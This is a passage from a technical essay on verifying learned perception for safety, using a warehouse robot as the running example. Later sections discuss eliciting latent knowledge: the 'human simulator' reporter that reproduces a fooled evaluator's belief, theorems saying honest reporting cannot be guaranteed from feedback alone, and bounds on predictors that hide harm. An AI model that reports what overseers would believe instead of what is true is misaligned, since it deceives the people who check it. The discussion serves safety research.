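In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below its limit until the car hit an obstacle. The networks had learned from the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction.

At each step, their own filter measures the error directly as the distance e between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next prediction, and evaluates the proposed action by the lowest safety value within that radius. In the slippery zone, e rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

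Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius. The designers choose a target α for the share of steps at which e may exceed q. The filter starts with α₁ = α and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of past errors. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each excess lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance when the error exceeds the radius in one step out of five.

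After T steps, the share of excesses differs from 0.2 by at most 17/T for these settings. This holds for any sequence of errors, even if new cases do not resemble old ones, which is useful for a robot in a changing environment. However, the bound applies only to the average over all steps. After 100 steps, the share may be anywhere from 3 to 37 per cent. After 1,000 steps, it is within 1.7 percentage points of the target, but the roughly 200 excesses may occur at any time. If a person is in the aisle for 20 of those steps, the radius could be too small in all 20.

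The complete filter is somewhat less general. Cao and Bansal cap the radius, because too large a radius would include latent states that no real situation produces. They choose the cap from recorded runs, so their theorem for the capped radius again assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. They acknowledge that the filter's recovery manoeuvres can violate this assumption if the recordings contain no such manoeuvres.

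The filter still did well on a real arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method. In simulation with altered timing, UNISafe had fewer failures, but it often stalled the robot.

Both replies mainly address errors in the world model's predictions. The distance e is between two latent states, so it does not measure whether the probe is right about the aisle. If the probe gives high scores to crouching workers, the robot can drive into the aisle even when the prediction is perfect and the radius is small. Applying adaptive conformal inference to the probe itself would require a label after each decision showing whether the aisle had really been empty, and in normal operation the robot might get that label only after hitting someone.

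## Formal verification of the probe

After training, the encoder and probe form a fixed program that takes the 49,152 numbers of a camera image, applies a long series of known arithmetic operations and returns a score. Developers can test this program on samples or use a verifier to prove statements about every image in some region, including images nobody has recorded. According to the fourth premise of the argument about probes, such a proof can't establish the soundness condition without a formal definition of "a person is in the aisle" over images.

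### Encoder and probe as one network

The linear probe alone is easy to verify. Suppose each latent coordinate zᵢ lies within rᵢ of a known value cᵢ. The lowest score the probe can return is then exactly

w·c + b − Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ,

because the worst case moves every coordinate against its weight. With 192 coordinates, a computer evaluates this almost instantly.

The encoder is the hard part to verify. A verifier can start with a range for each pixel and work out the range of every unit, layer by layer. These ranges soon become too wide because they ignore how units depend on one another. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The verifier can avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that return the larger of 0 and their input. Each such unit whose input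 could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues judged that the verification tools of the time handled only networks of modest size and gave guarantees for only part of the input space. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues considered the vision software of an automatic landing system far beyond what network verifiers could handle. Verifiers may be able to handle more now.

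Even a verifier that could handle any network would leave the main problem unsolved, because it could not prove that the probe is right about what an image shows. Suppose it proves, for one image with a score of 1.3, that the score stays above 0.9 when each pixel value changes by up to two levels. The proof covers up to 5⁴⁹¹⁵² images, and with a threshold of 0.8 the robot enters the aisle in every case. This is reassuring if the aisle is empty, but if the image shows a crouching worker whom the probe missed, the same proof establishes that the robot drives at the worker in all of these variations. The calculation is identical in both cases because it does not include whether a worker is present. The proof also does not carry over to the next moment, since a worker who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than two levels.

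### The regress

To prove soundness, the developers would have to describe a set O of images that includes every image of an occupied aisle. The proof then has two parts, where g(x) is again the camera image in situation x:

for every reachable x with a person in the aisle: g(x) is in O,
for every image o in O: s(E(o)) < τ.

A verifier can try to prove the second line. The first is a claim about people, light and lenses, and whether it is true depends on how the developers define O. If they use a rule about orange vests, O leaves out the visitor without one. If they use a second network, they need to know that it recognises every person. They could check that network against a third, but the third would need checking too, and so on until someone accepts a description of O on evidence from outside the proof. The perception specification gap therefore recurs in the definition of O.

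However, O doesn't have to be exact and can include images of empty aisles, though this causes more refusals. In an extreme version, the developers store a picture of the empty aisle and let O contain every image that differs from it by more than two levels in at least one pixel. The first line then means that a person always changes some pixel by at least three levels. This is plausible when nothing blocks the view, and it doesn't require anyone to define a person. But the robot would also stop whenever a lamp dimmed or somebody moved a box.

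The fourth premise is therefore slightly too strong. A proof needs only a formally defined set that contains every image showing a person, even if it also contains other images. But for the warehouse, nobody has a set that is both credible and narrow enough to let the robot work.

### Con_spec

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, try to bring the missing concepts into formal specifications with a language called Con_spec. It has two kinds of basic statement. predict(truck) is true if the classifier's top answer is "truck", and wheels > ears is true if the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than the concept "ears". Users combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or", as in

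predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

A classifier that violates this requirement may be calling something a truck for the wrong reasons. Users count a concept as present only if it is stronger than every concept on a list of irrelevant ones.

A statement in Con_spec needs a concept representation map, rep, before it can be true or false. For each concept, rep provides a function that takes an image and returns the concept's strength as a number, so wheels > ears is true of an image when the function for wheels returns the larger number. A model satisfies a specification only relative to a particular rep and a particular set of inputs. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only under the interpretation rep gives the concepts.

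rep is built from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The direction for the concept "metallic" in CLIP's latent space is the average of the encodings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the image's vector.

With this definition, a verifier would have to analyse CLIP's image encoder as well as the classifier. To avoid that, Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map with an offset, r(z) = Az + a, from the classifier's latent states to CLIP's. They choose A and a to minimise the average squared distance between r(z) and CLIP's own vector for the same image. They measure concepts on r(z), so a proof has to cover only a region of latent states, the map and the classifier's last layer.

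The same construction could express the warehouse predicate. Let q₁ and q₂ be the directions for "empty aisle" and "person in the aisle", both scaled to length 1. Each cosine divides by the length of r(z), which cancels when one compares the two, so "empty aisle" is the stronger concept exactly when

(q₁ − q₂)·(Az + a) > 0.

With w = Aᵀ(q₁ − q₂) and b = (q₁ − q₂)·a, this becomes w·z + b > 0. A comparison of two concepts in Con_spec is thus a linear probe with a threshold of zero. Its weights come from captions and a fitted map, while those of the developers' own probe come from labelled warehouse images. The advantages are that nobody has to label images by concept and that a works council could read and debate the captions. But the proof still has a learned premise, which is now that CLIP and the map measure what the words mean.

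### What the solver found

Mangal and colleagues applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier, on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. From the labels they derived 522 comparisons that should hold, such as wheels > wings for trucks. On test images of trucks and cars, most of these comparisons held most of the time, although those involving text on trucks held less often. The fitted map had an R² of 0.786.

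The formal step used only comparisons that held on more than 95 per cent of the training images. A solver then searched a region of latent space for a counterexample, a point that the classifier classifies as a truck but where the wrong concept is at least as strong as the right one. Because the classifier's last layer is linear, the search is a linear program and took at most a few seconds per specification.

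The solver usually found counterexamples. The regions were boxes that ran from the lowest to the highest value of each latent coordinate over a group of images. Smaller boxes gave milder violations, but the only boxes in which every specification held contained a single image each. This is partly because the solver can use any point in a box, including points that don't come from the images. Two latent states that differ in all 512 coordinates span a box with 2⁵¹² corners, only two of which come from the images. Mangal and colleagues would prefer to verify only the latent states of realistic images, but they note that nobody knows how to describe those mathematically without excluding some or including unrealistic ones.

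In one of their examples, ResNet18 misclassified a picture of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When they passed ResNet18's latent state through the map and classified the result with CLIP, the output was "ship". This is a problem for safety specifications because a concept measured on r(z) depends only on z, so it is the same for every situation on a fiber. If the warehouse encoder drops a distant worker, the formal predicate "person in the aisle" drops the worker too. Reading the concept from CLIP's own image encoder instead would make the definition independent of the model under test, but the proof would then have to cover a much larger network.

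Follow-up work uses the concepts to explain decisions. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that suffice for a prediction when all others are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. In one case, "harbour" was enough for the classifier to answer "ship". A developer could use this method to check whether a warehouse probe responds to orange vests rather than people.

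The method still relies on fitted linear maps to and from CLIP, and it adds two approximations. First, erasing one concept can alter the strength of others. Second, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model's output away from its original answer. This lets them show that a set of concepts is sufficient with a single run of the model. Otherwise they would have to check every combination of the remaining concepts, which is 2¹⁷, or 131,072, for a set of one concept out of 18. Their experiments support the assumption but do not prove it.

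### Perception contracts

A safety proof may not need a definition of the concept. Suppose a robot estimates its distance to the nearest person from camera images, brakes as soon as the estimate falls below 2 metres, and needs 1 metre to stop. If the estimate is never more than 0.5 metres too high, the robot starts braking at a true distance of at least 1.5 metres and stops at least 0.5 metres from the person. If the estimate were 1.2 metres too high, the robot might start braking at 0.8 metres and hit the person. The proof therefore requires only that the estimate is always less than 1 metre too high, and it can leave what a person looks like undefined.

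A perception contract generalises this. Let p(x, e) be the report of the perception software in physical state x under conditions e, such as the lighting. The contract M assigns to each state a set M(x) of permitted reports and has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: p(x, e) is in M(x) for all the states and conditions considered.
- Correctness: the system satisfies its safety requirement whenever it receives some report from M(x) at each step.

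If the perception software conforms to its contract, the system is proved correct under that contract, and the states considered include every reachable one, then the real system is safe. The correctness proof treats the perception software as a black box. A wider contract makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove, so the designers have to find a contract wide enough for the software to meet and narrow enough for the correctness proof to succeed.

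Li and colleagues did this for an aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres out and must stay within a sequence of shrinking boxes. Their algorithm fits a contract to simulated data and computes the paths the aircraft could take under that contract. If any path leaves the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a contract for which it could prove correctness. The removed conditions included a range of nearly normal daylight in which glare from a low sun hid the key points. In simulations under the removed conditions, 8 of 10 landings violated the requirement.

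The weak point is conformance, which Li and colleagues estimate from samples. If a share p̂ of n independent samples meets the contract, the true share is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n).

They used 40,000 samples, of which 92.4 per cent conformed, so for δ = 0.001 the bound is about 91.5 per cent, but the theorem requires 100 per cent. The inequality applies to a contract fixed in advance, and they fitted theirs to the same samples, though with so many samples this probably makes little difference. In 30 test landings, about 98.6 per cent of some 30,000 reports conformed, so roughly 14 reports per landing violated the contract. All 30 landings were safe, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

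### Correcting perception during operation

During operation the robot knows its perception report but not the true state, so it can't look up M(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reverse the contract. For a report y, they consider all states in which the contract permits y,

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)},

and let the controller act as if the most dangerous of these states were the true one. This is safe if the true state is in the set and if any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

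Miao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated cruise control, with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With ordinary vision networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and in the other 45 the car left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73 per cent) and lengthened journeys by an average of 2.8 per cent. In the remaining 12, the true state had at some point been outside the computed set. The researchers had trained another neural network to predict that set, using about 5,000 pairs of reports and true states, rather than deriving it from a proved contract.

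| System | Measured conformance | Outcome in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 92.4% | 30 of 30 landings safe |
| Drone flying through gates | 72.4% | 20 of 20 flights safe |
| Corrected cruise control | 91.2% | 42 of 54 scenarios safe |

The drone is a second case from Li and colleagues. The three systems differ too much for a strict comparison, but the drone had by far the lowest conformance and no failures. The share of conforming reports doesn't show whether the nonconforming ones are isolated, so that the controller can recover, or occur together, as in fog.

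### Weakest assumptions

Păsăreanu and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They leave the perception network out and compute what the rest of the system needs from it. Call the controller and the vehicle M₁, the camera and the network M₂, and the safety property P. The proof rule is

if M₁ satisfies P under assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

The algorithm works backwards from the error states of M₁ to find every sequence of reports that could lead to them. The assumption A forbids exactly these sequences, which makes it the weakest assumption that guarantees P.

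The test case is an aircraft on a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a separate controller steers by these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and 35 degrees of its direction. In the coarsest version, position and heading each have three possible values, and the assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for M₁. With 101 values for position, the assumption has 301 states and M₁ has 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds.

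The algorithm also yields requirements for single images. Suppose the aircraft is far to one side and heading for the near edge. Three of the network's nine possible reports are acceptable because they make the controller turn back: the correct report, one that gets the heading right but places the aircraft in the centre, and one that gets the position right but gives the heading as straight. In an appendix, Păsăreanu and colleagues give measured error rates for TaxiNet. If the errors in position and heading are independent, these rates imply that the network's report in this situation is exactly right about 31 per cent of the time and acceptable about 74 per cent of the time. The requirement is therefore much weaker than accurate perception, but about one report in four would still violate it.

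They consider it infeasible to prove that M₂ satisfies A, because that would take a model of the camera and its surroundings as well as an analysis of the network. So they also compute a stricter assumption that is only about the reports, and use it as a monitor that aborts when a forbidden sequence occurs. Safety then holds however badly the network performs, because the monitor can calculate where the aircraft must be from the known starting position and the commands. But the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer.

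### The warehouse robot's weakest assumption

This method helps much less with the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot enters an aisle whenever the probe reports "clear" and must never enter an occupied one. The algorithm works backwards from the error and arrives at the soundness condition, which forbids the report "clear" whenever the aisle is occupied and permits everything else. If the assumption can refer only to the reports, it has to forbid "clear" altogether, because neither a known starting position nor the commands determine where people walk.

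TaxiNet's requirements are loose because an aircraft drifts slowly and the controller can correct a wrong turn. The developers could loosen the robot's requirements too, by having it check the aisle 20 times as it approaches and cancel the trip after a single report of "occupied". The weakest assumption is then that the probe detects a person in at least one of the 20 images. This is easier to satisfy for a worker who walks about than for one who crouches motionless behind a box. The 20 images of the motionless worker are nearly the same, and the probe will probably miss the worker in all of them.

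### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulation tests and stated assumptions about the parts of a system into one probability. If one part meets its contract with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The tool records which evidence supports each step, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs.

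One example is a car with emergency braking that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. If two of the three are within a given error of the truth, so is the median. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy for cars of a certain width and the laser's accuracy in clear air. Both conditions hold in 35 per cent of the simulated situations, which therefore need no testing. After eight hours of simulation on the rest, Vin and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 94.59 per cent on the probability of keeping a safe distance, compared with 91.55 per cent from testing the whole system for the same time. For a drone, the corresponding bounds were 99.81 and 99.61 per cent.

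This is a practical way to reduce testing, but the reduction comes entirely from the conventional sensors. The camera has no guarantee, and the proof works because the other two readings outvote it. The simulation also contains no camera images for the learned model. Each simulated sensor reports the true distance plus an artificial error. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

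The researchers wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. The AI programming tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, a case of similar complexity, in a few minutes. If formal proofs become this quick to produce, most of the remaining work in such a safety argument will be supporting its assumptions with evidence.

### Establishing conformance

That evidence is statistical in all of these studies, so the limits of calibration apply to it as they do to a probe's miss rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only while conditions during use follow the distribution they sampled from.

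Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how well a contract holds in a new environment. They divide the physical states into cells and count how often the perception software gives each output in each cell. They compute confidence intervals from these counts, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of safe operation consistent with the intervals. For a new environment, they collect runs with known true states and estimate the probability that the new frequencies lie within the original intervals. The result is a nested statement, such as 95 per cent confidence that the system is safe with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

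Peper and colleagues' method yields one confidence value per cell. Using the lowest is the cautious choice, but they recommend the median because cells with few observations would otherwise dominate. The median distinguishes old surroundings from new ones well, but in a warehouse it could stay high while perception fails completely in the few cells with a worker at the far end of the aisle.

### Contracts for latent states

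Developers could also write a contract for the encoder that gives, for each physical situation x, a set M(x) of latent states that includes every z the encoder may produce in x. If the encoder meets the contract, M⁻¹(z) includes the fiber over z, along with some situations whose latent states are only close to z. A robot that stays out whenever M⁻¹(z) contains a situation in which the aisle is occupied then satisfies the soundness condition. For latent states that the dynamics model predicts, the developers would have to widen M by the prediction error.

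Such a contract requires physical coordinates for x. In the warehouse, position tags could supply them during recording, and whether the encoder conforms would be an empirical question, as it is for the landing software. Nobody has a suitable list of coordinates for sweets spilling from a bag, so nobody can write down M(x).

Even with coordinates, the developers can't prove correctness without a model of how x changes. Li and colleagues had the equations of flight, and Păsăreanu and colleagues had a table of the aircraft's moves. The warehouse developers would have to write down how the robot drives and how fast people can walk into an aisle. They would then prove safety using this handwritten model, with the learned encoder as a sensor, and the latent dynamics would no longer be part of the proof.

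## World models whose variables have meanings by design

A world model whose variables already had meanings would need no added probe. If one variable meant "no person is in the aisle", the specification could use it directly. People could write such variables by hand, train them to match measurements or name them in ordinary language. With any of these methods, they would still have to explain why the aisle must be empty when the variable is "true", and how anyone would discover an error.

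### The diamond in the vault

The simplest idea is to query the model for the information it contains. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why this is hard in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. A learned predictor takes video from a camera in the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions may tamper with the camera or put a fake in the diamond's place, so that the video seems to show the diamond while a thief has the real one.

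The predictor can get the video right only if its computation reflects the tampering. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is in the vault. The "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the predicted video would believe.

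| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like the first three, so both reporters fit it perfectly. Labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator. If the labellers are fooled in 5 of 1,000 cases, the direct translator disagrees with five labels and the human simulator with none.

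A probe trained on human labels has the same problem. Suppose the warehouse robot's world model has a memory, and a worker walks behind a pallet and crouches there. Ten seconds later, a labeller who sees only the current image marks the aisle as clear. The latent state may still represent the worker, but this label trains the probe to ignore that. A linear probe is too small to simulate a labeller in any detail, but it can match the labels by responding to whatever the labeller responds to, such as a visible vest.

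Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already computes what is happening in the scene. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and they know of no argument that rules out the simulator. They recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might find actions that fool every sensor.

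### What feedback on answers can't settle

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this worry. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system considers most probable. Training can reward only what an evaluator can judge.

Their first theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern. Every system that performs optimally then reproduces the evaluator's judgement, including the mistakes. The second theorem assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation. If the training method does not favour any of the equally capable systems, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. Giving the correct answer and giving the answer the evaluator would approve lead to the same best behaviour throughout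 training, so both receive the same score.

The second theorem establishes a possibility but not its likelihood. Methods that inspect a system's internals or favour simple systems may avoid it. But Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system share one set of variables with the same meanings. So even when everyone agrees on what "person in the aisle" means, feedback on the system's answers doesn't guarantee that they are honest.

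### Models written by people

People can avoid the reporter by writing the world model themselves. This was the plan of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a checked proof of safety. The proof would refer to mathematical models that teams of people had audited, and these models would be the "root of trust" for the certificate.

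Dalrymple's programme would build a general modelling language, and AI systems would help experts in each field write models in it. The language had to be readable by people and suitable for formal proof. Dalrymple did not expect anyone to list every kind of object in the world by hand.

In the warehouse, such a model could give each person a position on the floor plan and a top speed of 2 metres per second. "No person is in the aisle" then means that none of these positions lies within a certain rectangle. If the only way in is a door 5 metres from the aisle, and nobody was in the aisle or between it and the door two seconds ago, then nobody is in the aisle now, because a person can cover at most 4 metres in that time. A works council can read this model and object that it leaves out a second door or people who run.

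This definition is clear, and training cannot change it. But the proof assumes that the aisle was empty two seconds ago, which the robot has to learn from its camera. The link from the image to the positions in the model is therefore unproved. An audit can find the missing door. To catch errors during operation, a second version of *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) includes monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the model. Such a monitor would detect a person who suddenly appeared in the middle of the aisle, since nobody can get there without passing the door. Like a monitor on latent states, though, it would miss anyone the perception software never reported.

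The programme has changed course since 2024. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part because AI was improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that part to the modelling and proof tools. According to ARIA's programme page *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects could finish. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026 and made cybersecurity the initial focus. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a rolling call for cybersecurity work and several active projects on the theory of modelling, including one on world models built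 from events.

ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to problems with perception. Still, the new focus suits the method, because a variable in a model of a program stands for the contents of a memory location, which the computer can read without a camera or a classifier. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a small, formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Her list of possible later applications includes "robotics in human environments", which would again require linking images to variables.

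Some physical applications lie in between. ARIA describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they work with. A variable for the number of boxes in a storeroom can also have the wrong value, but someone can check it by counting the boxes.

### Variables with physical units

Developers can also keep a learned perception system but make it produce physical quantities. One way is segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to each person. Geometry then turns the marked region into a position on the floor plan. If the camera is H metres above a level floor and sees a person's feet at an angle θ below the horizontal, the person's distance along the floor is

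d = H / tan θ.

The model can then predict movement with ordinary mechanics instead of trained latent dynamics.

Such a variable is much easier to check than a coordinate of z. Developers can compare its value with a tape-measure reading, and physics limits how fast it can change. If a tracked person vanishes from the middle of an aisle within a tenth of a second, something must be wrong, and the robot can stop.

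Engineers can use the formula to see how some errors arise. Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres high, a worker stands 8 metres away and a box hides the lowest 40 centimetres of the worker's legs. The lowest visible point is 0.8 metres below the camera, so tan θ is 0.1 and the formula gives 12 metres. If the aisle ends at 10 metres, the model puts the worker outside it. Engineers can foresee this error and allow for it. But the step from pixels to "person" still depends on a network trained on labelled pictures, and no formula predicts whether that network will mark any pixels for a worker in grey overalls crouching beside a grey shelf.

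Another way is to supervise the latent state directly. Suppose workers wear position tags while the robot records its training data, and p is the position of the nearest one. The developers add a term to the world model's loss:

‖(z₁, z₂) − p‖².

This prevents arbitrary rotations of the latent space, because a rotation that mixed z₁ with the brightness of the lamps would increase the loss. The first two coordinates now have stated meanings, in metres. However, reading z₁ is the same as applying a linear probe with weights (1, 0, …, 0) and no offset. The developers have fixed the probe's weights and trained the encoder to suit them, much as with the safety readout for the cart and pole. The accuracy of z₁ in a new situation still has to be tested.

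The tags improve the labels. If the recordings include workers behind pallets, a model that tracks only visible people will make errors on those workers, so training can teach the model to distinguish "present" from "visible". But a visitor without a tag counts as absent in training and in any test that uses the tags.

### A harm variable taken as given

All the models so far commit to one account of the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead keep many "theories". Each theory τ gives probabilities for the observations and for a yes-or-no variable H, which stands for harm. The data D determine how plausible each theory is. Before the system permits an action in context x, it looks for the theory that maximises

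P(τ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ, D),

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. This picks out a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic:

| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Here the system chooses C, estimates the risk at 90 per cent and blocks the action. If more data reduce the plausibility of B to 0.01 and of C to 0.001, A has the largest product and the estimate falls to 1 per cent.

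Bengio and colleagues prove that this caution is eventually enough when observations are independent and come from one fixed source. If the set of theories is countable and includes the true one, with a prior probability above zero, then after some finite number of observations the estimate is never below the true theory's probability of harm. They also address dependent observations. Their approach is a strong answer to uncertainty about how the world works, and it doesn't require anyone to write down a formula for harm.

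It does require information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce it to future work. They assume that someone has specified the notion of harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the different theories reflect any ambiguity in it. In the warehouse, H could mean that the robot enters an occupied aisle. H appears in the data only if a labeller, a tag or an accident report records it. Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent might reach a state in which harm is "recorded" as absent although it has occurred.

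If the data contain no record of H, more observations may not help. Take two theories that predict exactly the same images. According to A, aisles with a certain pallet in them are almost always empty, and entering one does harm 1 per cent of the time. According to B, half of them hide a worker. Every image is equally probable under both theories, so

P(B | D) / P(A | D) = P(B) / P(A),

however many images the robot collects. If B starts with a probability of 0.001, its product stays at 0.0005 while A's stays at about 0.01. The system chooses A and reports a risk of 1 per cent, even if B is true and the risk is 50 per cent.

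This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that any two theories make different predictions about the observations. The method can still protect the worker. If B's prior is 5 per cent, its product is 0.025, which exceeds A's 0.0095, so the robot stays out. But that protection depends on a prior someone chose, and somebody has to look behind the pallets to find out which theory is right.

### Statements in ordinary language

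In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) name each true-or-false variable with a statement, such as "No person is in aisle 7 at 10:15". A predictor estimates the probability of one statement given others. They call the predictor disinterested because its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions.

This approach divides the training data into two kinds. It treats direct measurements, results of computations and proved statements as facts. It records everything else as a claim that somebody made, for example "Labeller 12 marked aisle 7 as clear". The claim itself becomes a latent variable, and the model's explanation of why the labeller made it has to account for whether it is true.

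Of these proposals, this is the best reply to the human simulator. A probe trained on the label "clear" is penalised whenever it disagrees with the labeller, but the predictor can infer that the labeller was wrong. Suppose 2 per cent of aisles are occupied, labellers mark 99 per cent of empty aisles and 10 per cent of occupied ones as clear, and all sources of evidence err independently. After a label of "clear", the probability that the aisle is occupied is about 0.2 per cent. If a position tag then gives a reading inside the aisle, which happens for 95 per cent of occupied aisles and 1 per cent of empty ones, the probability rises to 16 per cent. If an infrared camera also shows a warm spot, which it does for 90 per cent of occupied aisles and 2 per cent of empty ones, the probability rises to 90 per cent. The developers can also ask separately whether the aisle is empty and whether a labeller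 would call it empty.

The sentence still has to have the same meaning in the predictor as it does for people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the data will ensure this, because the sentence's meaning has to account for its paraphrases and translations, the statements that contradict it, the relevant measurements and the claims of many different people. A variable with some other, hidden meaning would generally explain these data less well and take longer to describe. They present this as an assumption and propose tests, such as checking whether rewording a question changes the answer.

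The argument is convincing for common situations, which have plenty of varied evidence, but weaker for rare ones. Suppose the variable is meant to track whether a person is in the aisle but actually tracks whether a person is visible there. The two meanings differ only when a worker is hidden, and if tags and infrared images seldom cover those cases, the wrong meaning explains the data almost as well as the right one. A measurement that doesn't depend on sight could reveal the error. Rewording the question wouldn't, because "nobody is in the aisle" and "the aisle is free of people" would both be judged by whether anyone is visible.

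Bengio and colleagues directly address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A component called the Explainer must state in words the latent variables behind a prediction, and the predictor assigns a probability to each one. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion makes these probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved", because the network might encode beliefs that never appear in its statements.

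Friedl and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this one (Francis Rhys Ward), write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, the research programme that includes the predictor. However, their second theorem assumes training on an evaluator's best guesses. The predictor treats such guesses as evidence, so the theorem affects it only to the extent that the rest of the data do not distinguish what is true from what people believe.

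The main safety theorem in the 2026 proposal addresses a different danger, a predictor that systematically hides harm. It states that

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor from training would be at most one in a billion. The theorem assumes that R is tiny and C is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a random predictor would hardly ever produce. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward causing harm.

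A robot can hit a worker if it underestimates the risk just once. Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and it measures risk relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. If the data don't show that workers crouch behind pallets, the ideal reasoner may underestimate the risk too. The theorem is therefore relevant to a predictor that deceives its users, but it can't replace the soundness condition for a robot that has to detect people.

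### Variables that two models must share

Friedl and colleagues' theorems assume shared variables, and the 2026 proposal relies on language to provide them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when two models that make the same predictions about the observations must have corresponding variables, even if each model learned its own.

In the simplest case, the observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as simultaneous images from two cameras. A latent variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

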